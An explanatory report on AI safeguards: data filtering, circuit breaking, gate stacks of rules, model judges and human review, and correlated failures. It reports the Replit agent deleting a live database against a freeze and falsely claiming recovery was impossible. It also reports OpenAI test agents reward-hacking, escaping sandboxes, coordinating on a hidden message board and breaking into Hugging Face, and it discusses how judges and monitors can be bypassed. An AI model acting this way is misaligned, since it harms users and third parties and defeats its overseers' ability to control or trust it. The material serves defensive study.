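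The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. The team thinks good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP's documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good an attacker's texts would have to be, so it is hard to estimate protection from the number of steps.

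The team also tried teaching models falsehoods about the subject. They had another AI system rewrite the WMDP documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the second training phase. This did not improve on filtering, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

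### Knowledge that arrives with the question

Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information it reads later. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper. In the closed-book version, the model received only the question. In the open-book version, it also received the summary, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered one.

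The office assistant has the same weakness. Its developer may have removed every dangerous text from the training data, but if the assistant can search the web, it can fetch a similar text and use it. Preventing that takes a separate control, such as a filter on search results.

The team argues that this is less of a concern because a person with such a search tool could look up the information without the model's help. That is fair for a model that only repeats what it finds, but less convincing for one that can explain a difficult paper to a beginner or combine the findings of several papers.

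### What circuit breaking added

Since filtering removes knowledge and circuit breaking blocks its use, the team also applied both to the same model.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example questions and answers in the prompt | Weaker than circuit breaking | Fairly strong | Strong |
| Fine-tuning on the dangerous subject | Strong | Weak | Strong, perhaps slightly more so |
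| The answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also supplied | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Circuit breaking protected against the use of dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering did not prevent. Models with this defence tended to answer wrongly even when the prompt contained the correct answer. Circuit breaking also made filtered models more resistant to attacks that tamper directly with their internal activity. It added little against fine-tuning, where filtering already provided most of the protection.

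Neither filtering nor circuit breaking, alone or together, stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the dangerous information. Filtering has no effect on supplied information, so only circuit breaking protects against it, and fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. Multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how often the combined defences fail would be a mistake here, because an attacker who can alter the model can combine the methods that defeat each one.

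Filtering may also work better for removing facts than for shaping behaviour. Earlier experiments removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that specialist facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. If they are right, filtering can keep knowledge of virology out of a model, but developers will need other means to make it refuse harmful requests.

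### Why open-weight models depend on this level

A model's weights are its parameters after training. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights on servers it controls or rents. Every request passes through software that can screen the question and the answer and alert staff, who can ban an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so people who run the model on their own computers bypass all these controls. Attackers won't add their own filters, though a hospital that downloads the model may well do so.

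Model-level controls travel with the weights, but anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the controls away. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is therefore the most durable protection, although enough fine-tuning can weaken it too. If the filter missed an important set of documents, the developer can't correct the copies already downloaded.

At the organisational level, the developer can still intervene, but only before it publishes the model's weights. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned the company's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve with it. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. Such a test can justify a release, but it can't account for stronger attacks that the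 developer doesn't think of.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried a form of data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model far larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The model belongs to a class with about 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot published its weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the work in detail. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced this to security material in a late phase of general training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. (Tasks are training data too, and faulty ones played a part in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.) Moonshot removed the security material from both phases and kept the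 general programming tasks.

The company then tested versions trained with and without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's code and a short hint, and had to gain the ability to run commands of its own on the target. It had three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores together with those of two other open-weight models:

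| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points over K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain.

One reason is that Moonshot started with a model that was already trained. In its launch post on the Kimi website, the company describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, so anything K3 had learned about hacking from its original training texts was still there. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. The subject probably matters too. A model that understands operating systems and can find ordinary bugs already has most of what it needs to find dangerous ones,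 and Moonshot could hardly remove that knowledge without ruining the model's ability to program. The biology in *Deep Ignorance* was easier to isolate.

Outside tests confirm that a lot of ability remained. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, placed K3 well below the leading closed models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so on 20 tasks on average. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched the closed Anthropic model, which dates from June, on three simulated company networks, although neither completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to trick or modify it. Martin's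 *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reported that each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

In Moonshot's defence, Maier reports that it aimed only to avoid pushing open-weight models beyond what the best closed models could already do. AISI's results broadly fit that aim, since open models still trailed closed ones by roughly the four to seven months the institute had estimated in July. But the same ability is more dangerous when nobody can monitor its use. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and monitors how people use it, and Moonshot can do neither with published weights.

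The table also shows that attackers can still use the most capable open model from other developers, however carefully one developer filters its data. An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's model, which did better on the same test.

### Making the removal last

Several research groups are trying to improve on removing whole documents before training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents and removing the whole document discards the useful text too. They tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. This is encouraging because model size is one of the main doubts about *Deep Ignorance*, although 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny compared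 with Kimi.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression. Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict text better. At intervals, they reversed this adjustment for the unwanted subject, so that the model got worse at predicting text about it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Suppression can make a model somewhat worse at subjects it is supposed to keep, but this trade-off improved as the models grew. If the result holds for dangerous subjects and much larger models, it would weaken the objection that an attacker need only fine-tune a little longer.

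Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences as language models learn from text, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that ESM3-open's developers left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. They could not tell how much of the lost ability had come back, because nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. The developers had published their models without knowing how long filtering, the main safeguard, would last.

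### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data also takes it away from people who use it to prevent harm. People who repair software need to know how attackers break it, and vaccine developers study how viruses spread. Saxe (2026) makes this objection about hacking in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. Defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so Saxe thinks new tools may help defenders more.

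Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, adds that some warnings have not come true. In Lambert's judgment, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached the hacking ability that had caused alarm when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, yet little seemed to have changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert wrote that an open release of Mythos would have been more or less fine. After a wave of critical software flaws came to light in October, Lambert still largely stands by the claim but is now "nervous about it", and concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a costly change in how the industry handles software. A few weeks without visible damage were not strong evidence of safety, since an attacker may need months to exploit a flaw and cause such damage.

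The objection has a good answer for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use what it reads can be an advantage. A developer can keep the removed knowledge in a separate database and connect it only for vetted users, such as a vaccine laboratory. This gives defenders what they need, provided that the developer controls access to the database. In a similar spirit, Saxe proposes that developers of closed models make the strongest hacking abilities widely available, but watch for abuse and respond quickly.

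That answer doesn't work for open weights, because nobody can restrict what people give a downloaded model to read. Legitimate users can still fine-tune the model on their own material. A vaccine laboratory has papers and expert staff, so the shortage of good data that may hold back an attacker should be less of a problem for it. The burden would fall mostly on small groups without such resources, which are also among those that benefit most from free models.

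Filtering has a stronger case in biology than in hacking, where the objection carries more weight. Defenders have more use for hacking knowledge because a company can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it, and the same model that found the flaw can help write the fix. Even a quick vaccine against a new virus, by contrast, takes months to develop and distribute. Dangerous biological facts are also easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns, so filtering removes more of the danger in biology.

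*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, describes removing dangerous abilities through data curation as an open research question. It suggests releasing capable models in stages. Defenders could first work with a version that the company hosts and monitors, and the weights could follow if the evidence supports it. This delays the benefits of an open model, and the company acknowledges that the stages must move quickly for defenders to learn anything useful from them. But excessive caution is easier to correct than premature release, because published weights cannot be recalled.

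## Checks on an agent's actions, and whether they fail together

Filtering training data can't prevent harm that takes only ordinary skills. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language descriptions, deleted a company's live database. Its user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had told it not to change anything. Any novice programmer with the same access could have deleted the database.

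### An instruction and a permission

Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", a ban on changes to the live system. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said he had given the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore them, but Replit's rollback function, which returns a database to an earlier state, worked when he tried it.

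The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. Models usually follow such instructions, but nothing outside the model enforced this one. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, though a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. The deletion was possible because Replit had given the agent direct access to live data. According to SaaStr, Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin's team had not realised.

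With a permission, by contrast, the database software checks whether the account sending a command is allowed to delete records, and rejects the command if it isn't. The check doesn't depend on whether the model forgot the freeze, misunderstood it or was following an instruction that an attacker had planted.

Within 72 hours, Replit announced several changes. It began giving each app separate development and live databases and, by default, confining the agent to the development database. It improved the rollback function and gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation so that the agent could describe the recovery options correctly. It also announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without it changing anything.

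Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, describes a stricter arrangement. The agent can read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach the live one only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

This prevents data from being lost the way Lemkin's was, but only in databases that Replit manages. An app connected to a database elsewhere depends on the permissions its owner set there. Some older apps may also still use one database for both their development and live versions, and the documentation explains how to recognise them. Separating the databases also doesn't freeze the code. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would provide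 one.

The false claim about recovery exposed another weakness. The rollback control worked, but Lemkin's information about it came from the agent that had just deleted the data. If he had believed the agent, one faulty component would have both deleted the data and kept him from recovering it.

### How a gate stack works

Permissions are often too coarse for the work. A coding agent has to run commands and edit files, and the permission that lets it delete a temporary file may also let it delete a week's work. Developers therefore add a stack of gates, which typically has three parts:

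- Fixed rules compare the text of an action with known patterns, such as a command that erases a whole disk. They are quick and always give the same answer, but they miss dangerous actions that match no pattern.
- A language model acts as a judge. It reads the proposed action and decides whether to allow it. It can recognise danger in unfamiliar wording, though its verdicts vary and a cleverly written action can mislead it.
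- A person decides the cases that the rules or the judge pass on.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes layered checks on the actions of the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has approved in advance. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later. A model judge examines everything else, including system commands and web requests. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

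The order of these steps creates a possible bypass. If a user has approved all Python programs, the agent could put almost any action into one and run it without the judge checking it. Anthropic suspends such broad approvals while the judge is in use. The precaution matters because by June 2026 nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written their own rules letting some commands skip approval, and many of those rules were this broad.

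The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the judge to approve something dangerous. It also removes the documents the agent has read, since these could contain planted instructions.

The judge works in two steps. The first gives a quick verdict, and the second reasons carefully about any action the first flags. The judge blocks an action only if both steps flag it. Adding the second step therefore raises the miss rate, unlike adding a control to a stack in which any one control can block. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the first step alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. The second step also cut the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more misses because users would not tolerate so many interruptions.

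In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The request could be mistaken for permission, but the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

### What human review adds

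People are the last check in the stack, and they often approve whatever the software shows them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. They recorded whether the tester approved it, and ran the model judge on the same commands.

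| | Judge blocked | Judge missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers missed 86.4% of the commands and the judge missed 11.0%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 100 of the same commands (86.4% × 11.0% = 9.5%), but they both missed 110. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of those the judge let through, where a second check is useful. Sending every action to both would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% with the judge alone to 10.4%.

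Anthropic was promoting the judge as a replacement for these approvals, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Both are reasons to expect real users to do somewhat better. The decline with repetition is harder to dismiss. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Uber's operator similarly stopped watching a road on which nothing had gone wrong.

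People push back more on larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. A user who rejects a plan may only have wanted something else, but has at least read it. A company that depends on human review would probably do better to ask for it rarely. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

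### Measuring joint misses

The case for a gate stack usually rests on the assumption that the gates fail independently. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested that assumption on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as changing a database or sending a password to another computer. Each action was labelled allow, warn or block, and 560 were labelled block. A miss means a gate failed to stop one of these 560.

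The rule layer consisted of 174 text patterns. The four judges were language models, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They received the proposed action without its written description, because the description often named the threat. Yang scored the results twice, once counting an escalation to a person as a catch and once not, to see how much that choice affected them. The first results below count it as a catch.

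The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Independent failures would give a joint miss rate of

13.4% × 10.5% = 1.4%.

The two together missed seven actions, or 1.3%, which is very close to the prediction. A second judge also missed 10.5%. For the two judges, independence predicts

10.5% × 10.5% = 1.1%,

but both missed the same 29 actions, or 5.2%.

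The first judge missed 59 actions. The rule layer also missed seven of these (12%), about the same as its miss rate on all the actions. The second judge missed 29 of them (49%), nearly five times its overall rate.

Yang summarises such results as a number of effective layers. If n independent gates each missed a share g, they would together miss gⁿ. Solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

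where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For two gates, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. For the rule layer and the judge,

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(√(0.134 × 0.105)) = 4.38 / 2.13 ≈ 2.06,

and for the two judges,

n = ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.32.

The rule layer and the judge were thus as effective together as two independent gates, while adding a second judge to the first gave only about a third of the benefit of adding an independent gate.

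When the separate miss rates are very different, the formula can make checks look more independent than they are. It gives 1.92 for the testers and the judge in Anthropic's study, which looks almost like independence, but it would give 1.88 even if the testers had caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value beside each result. For two judges with equal miss rates, that value is exactly 1.

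Yang also reports phi, a measure of how closely two lists of hits and misses match. Phi is 0 when a miss by one gate does not change the chance of a miss by the other, and 1 when both miss exactly the same cases. It is negative when they tend to miss different cases. The counts above give a phi of about 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rule layer and the judge. The correlation was statistically significant for all six pairs of judges, but for none of the four pairs of the rule layer with a judge.

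### What makes a gate worth adding

Adding more judges helped surprisingly little. If escalations count as misses, all four judges together missed 19 of the 560 actions, while the rule layer paired with any single judge missed between 7 and 14. A company with one judge would therefore have gained more from adding these simple text patterns than from adding three more language models.

Using judges from different companies did not help much either. Yang later added a judge from DeepSeek and ran it on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave between 1.26 and 1.43 effective layers, about the same as pairing two Anthropic judges.

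A gate's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to other gates. Yang added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting escalations as misses. But the improved layer caught nothing extra when combined with any three of the judges, because those judges had already caught nearly all the actions that the new rules stopped. A much cruder list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed.

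### Why judges miss the same cases

Two gates can fail together because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula that follows earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee on separately written programs:

joint miss rate = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance.

The covariance here measures how far the cases one gate tends to miss are also the cases the other tends to miss. In the earlier example of crude and subtle attacks, where the two controls together missed 5%, the product of the miss rates accounts for 1 percentage point and the covariance for the other 4. People working separately also make correlated mistakes. When Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

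Language models may also fail together because developers train them on much of the same text and in similar ways. Ghanem argues that two models can then learn the same patterns for normal, safe code, even when unrelated companies run them. Fixed rules and mathematical proofs aren't learned from such text, so Ghanem expects them to provide an independent check for the kinds of fault they cover. A human reviewer can also provide one, but not after reading the machine's verdict, which is likely to influence the reviewer's own.

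To estimate how much of the overlap came from the difficulty of the actions, Yang scored each action by the number of other gates that had missed it, then compared actions with similar scores. Difficulty explained 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which gates supplied the score and how escalations were counted. The remainder does not prove a shared mechanism, because the scores measure difficulty imperfectly.

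If the models that judge an agent's actions miss the same problems because they share faults from their training, a model with very different training might catch those problems. If they miss them because the text of an action contains too little information, giving every judge the missing information might do more good than adding another judge. For example, a judge might be unable to tell from the text whether a folder holds scratch files or the only copy of a company's accounts.

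### How far the result carries

Yang developed the rule layer, and all three collections of test actions came from the same project. The first was used to tune the rules. When a case in the second exposed a missing rule, the project added the rule and kept the case. The third covered areas nobody had written rules for, including cloud accounts and software supply chains. The rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) in the third collection, compared with about 6% in each of the other two. A gate with a 52.9% miss rate would let through about half of what another gate misses, even if the two failed independently.

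Results were also less favourable on another research team's collection of 598 risky shell commands. Every gate missed most of the 558 commands that all three Anthropic judges assessed. When the rule layer was paired with a judge, their failures were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A company should therefore expect its rules to help less when agents start doing new kinds of work, and should measure the stack again when that happens.

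The near-perfect agreement with the multiplication rule also rests on only seven joint misses, and the 95% interval for the 2.06 effective layers runs from 1.72 to 2.48. The result did not pass a formal test for independence that Yang set before collecting the main judges' verdicts. Yang found no detectable correlation between rules and judges, but could not rule one out.

Several conclusions changed depending on how escalations were counted. The OpenAI judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. If all 47 count as catches, this judge missed only 1.4% and was the most accurate of the four. If none do, it missed 9.8% and did not stand out. Yang could not settle which count is right because the experiment had no human reviewers. Anthropic's study suggests that counting every escalation as a catch is much too generous when the reviewer has already clicked through dozens of requests.

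Identifying the judges was also a problem in practice. Yang requested one version of an Anthropic model, but a different version answered in 50 of 112 batches. Usually the only sign was in a field that recorded the model used for each call. A company that measures its stack once and relies on that figure could later be running a different stack without knowing it.

### Training methods that share weaknesses

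The question of joint failure also applies to the training methods meant to make a model safe in the first place. Dung and Mai compared seven of them, known as alignment techniques:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that it will learn the intended behaviour despite the supervisor's mistakes.
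- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: developers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it. Circuit breaking belongs to this group.
- *Scientist AI*: a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do, and developers train a stronger model on the results.

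They then listed seven conditions under which a technique might fail and considered each of the 49 combinations of technique and condition. They ran no experiments, and based their judgements on the published research and their own reasoning about how each technique works.

| Condition | Techniques judged vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
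| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on one narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
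| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training for good behaviour carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six weaknesses, and human feedback has five of them. All three techniques rely on judging a model's outputs and adjust the model after it has learned most of its abilities. They also fit more easily than the other techniques into the way companies train models now. Because their weaknesses overlap, a company that used all three would have much less protection than it might expect from three techniques.

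By contrast, debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the dangerous carry-over from training to new situations. Dung and Mai suggest studying the two together. This is a reasonable research direction, but nobody has yet shown that debate can be built into the training of a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification look strong in most rows, but their main weakness is cost, so developers may never use them.

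Another pair of researchers could easily fill in the table differently. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and they left three combinations undecided. Their text also conflicts with the table in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the discussion that systems trained this way may be prone to both.

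Even a perfect version of the table could not provide a joint miss rate, because it does not show how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails when the condition holds. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to sudden jumps in ability might still fail on different occasions. The table is most useful as a list of combinations to test, and it gives good reason to doubt any safety case that relies on the first three techniques being separate layers.

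### An adversary who looks for the overlap

All these comparisons concern controls that happen to fail together, but an intelligent adversary can make them do so on purpose. If an attacker finds one of the seven actions that both Yang's rule layer and the judge missed, the attacker can use it every time, and a joint miss rate of 1.3% becomes 100%. This works even if the two gates have nothing in common. On this view, correlations measured on ordinary cases are almost irrelevant to security, and methods borrowed from nuclear engineering are misleading because hazards such as floods, unlike attackers, do not search for weak points.

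Yang accepts much of this objection. Nobody adapted the test actions to defeat the gates, and Yang warns that two effective layers do not protect against an attack aimed at the cases both gates miss. The objection is even more serious for Dung and Mai, because the adversary they worry about may be the model itself. A model that pretends to be aligned could look for behaviour that satisfies all its training methods at once.

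But ordinary correlations are still useful to a defender. An attacker who knows the gates can do at least as well as one who picks dangerous actions at random, so the average joint miss rate is a minimum for a competent attacker's success rate. If two judges already miss the same 5.2% when nobody is trying to fool them, the defender has no reason to expect better under attack. Measuring the joint miss rate can therefore rule out a stack but cannot prove one secure.

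The size of the overlap also affects how long an attacker has to search. Suppose an attacker knows nothing about the gates, tries dangerous actions at random, and loses access after three blocked attempts in a row. With a joint miss rate of 1.25%, the chance of getting something through in those three attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)³ = 3.7%.

With the two judges' rate of 5.2%, it is 14.7%. This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere, for instance by renting the same judge and copying the rules. The value of a small overlap therefore depends on whether the defender can keep the gates private, limit the number of attempts and react to failed ones.

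Disguising an action to evade one gate may make it more conspicuous to another. For example, encoding a command to get past fixed rules could make it look more suspicious to a language model. Yang's data fit this idea, since disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than undisguised ones of similar difficulty. But the comparison included at most three joint misses among the most heavily disguised commands, and nobody had designed the disguises to fool these particular judges.

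A few tests have used real attackers, which makes them more informative. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked Anthropic's judge and shared some of the successful attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's judge switched on. However, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the new ones, which makes the result less reassuring.

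Yang also cites a study in which Alotaibi and colleagues tested seven defences against attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. In this study, the attacker did adapt. Phi was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all fifteen pairs of defences they could measure. The attacker may have caused some of this correlation, but all seven defences also depended on the same underlying model, so the study can't show how much. To find out whether rules and judges stay independent under attack, somebody would have to test the whole stack against an attacker and count the joint misses again.

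Much of the harm agents do involves no attacker. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent may take a dangerous action: it goes beyond what the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake, it obeys planted instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. At the time of writing, the company said it did not see the fourth in practice. In the first two cases, nobody is choosing actions to exploit the gates, so Yang's kind of measurement is the right one. The Replit deletion was probably one of these cases.

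Where an adversary is likely, the defender should rely less on gates that have to recognise danger. Replit's read-only copy rejects deletions however the request is worded. To get around this, an attacker would need to find a flaw in the database software, steal an account with more rights, or get the user to approve a harmful change when publishing the app.

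## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

An AI agent can be an adversary that searches for the unguarded route. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this; they were stuck on a test of hacking ability and looked for another way to pass it.

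The most detailed account is OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two of its three investigators worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a flag, a piece of data hidden in the target. OpenAI ran these tasks in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes need to install ordinary software, so the sandboxes could fetch packages from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network.

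Agents first misused the package service during training. On 8 May, one had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it could not open. It tried to reach them through the service and failed, but left a stray file behind. On 12 May, another agent, which lacked a file of protein data, left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, more agents came across such notes and began leaving their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to get onto the internet.

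On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym made themselves administrators of the service. Their heavy traffic crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

On the evening of 8 July an agent started a new message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. The next day agents took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents used stolen access and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to begin running commands on its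 servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of servers managed together). They copied private data and four private code repositories before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, not yet knowing that its own agents were the intruders, asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials connected with the package service. Staff traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had taken over a cluster in OpenAI's own research network. On 20 July the two companies compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

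### Training tasks that rewarded cheating

Reward hacking means scoring well on a training task or test without doing it as intended. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring attempts. If a task is broken, so that the permitted tools can't produce the required result, only attempts that break the rules score, and the model learns from those.

OpenAI gives an example from training the models involved. An agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and scored well.

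OpenAI repairs such tasks when it finds them, but its training runs are so large that it misses some. After the incident, it reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during one of the main model's training runs.

Faulty tasks are harder to remove from training data than texts on virology. A request to set the time on a post contains nothing dangerous, so a list of suspicious terms would not catch it. A developer would have to check that each task can be done with the tools provided, or look at how the high-scoring attempts got their scores. The agents also learned something more general than a fact, which is that trying the surrounding systems can work when the proper tool is missing.

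ExploitGym put them in that position again. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the experts who built the test had suspected that some tasks were impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

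(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

The number of impossible tasks could be even higher. METR cites an estimate by the test's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks. If that is right, models must have passed about 70 of them by other means, and OpenAI's earlier results on the test would overstate what the models could do.

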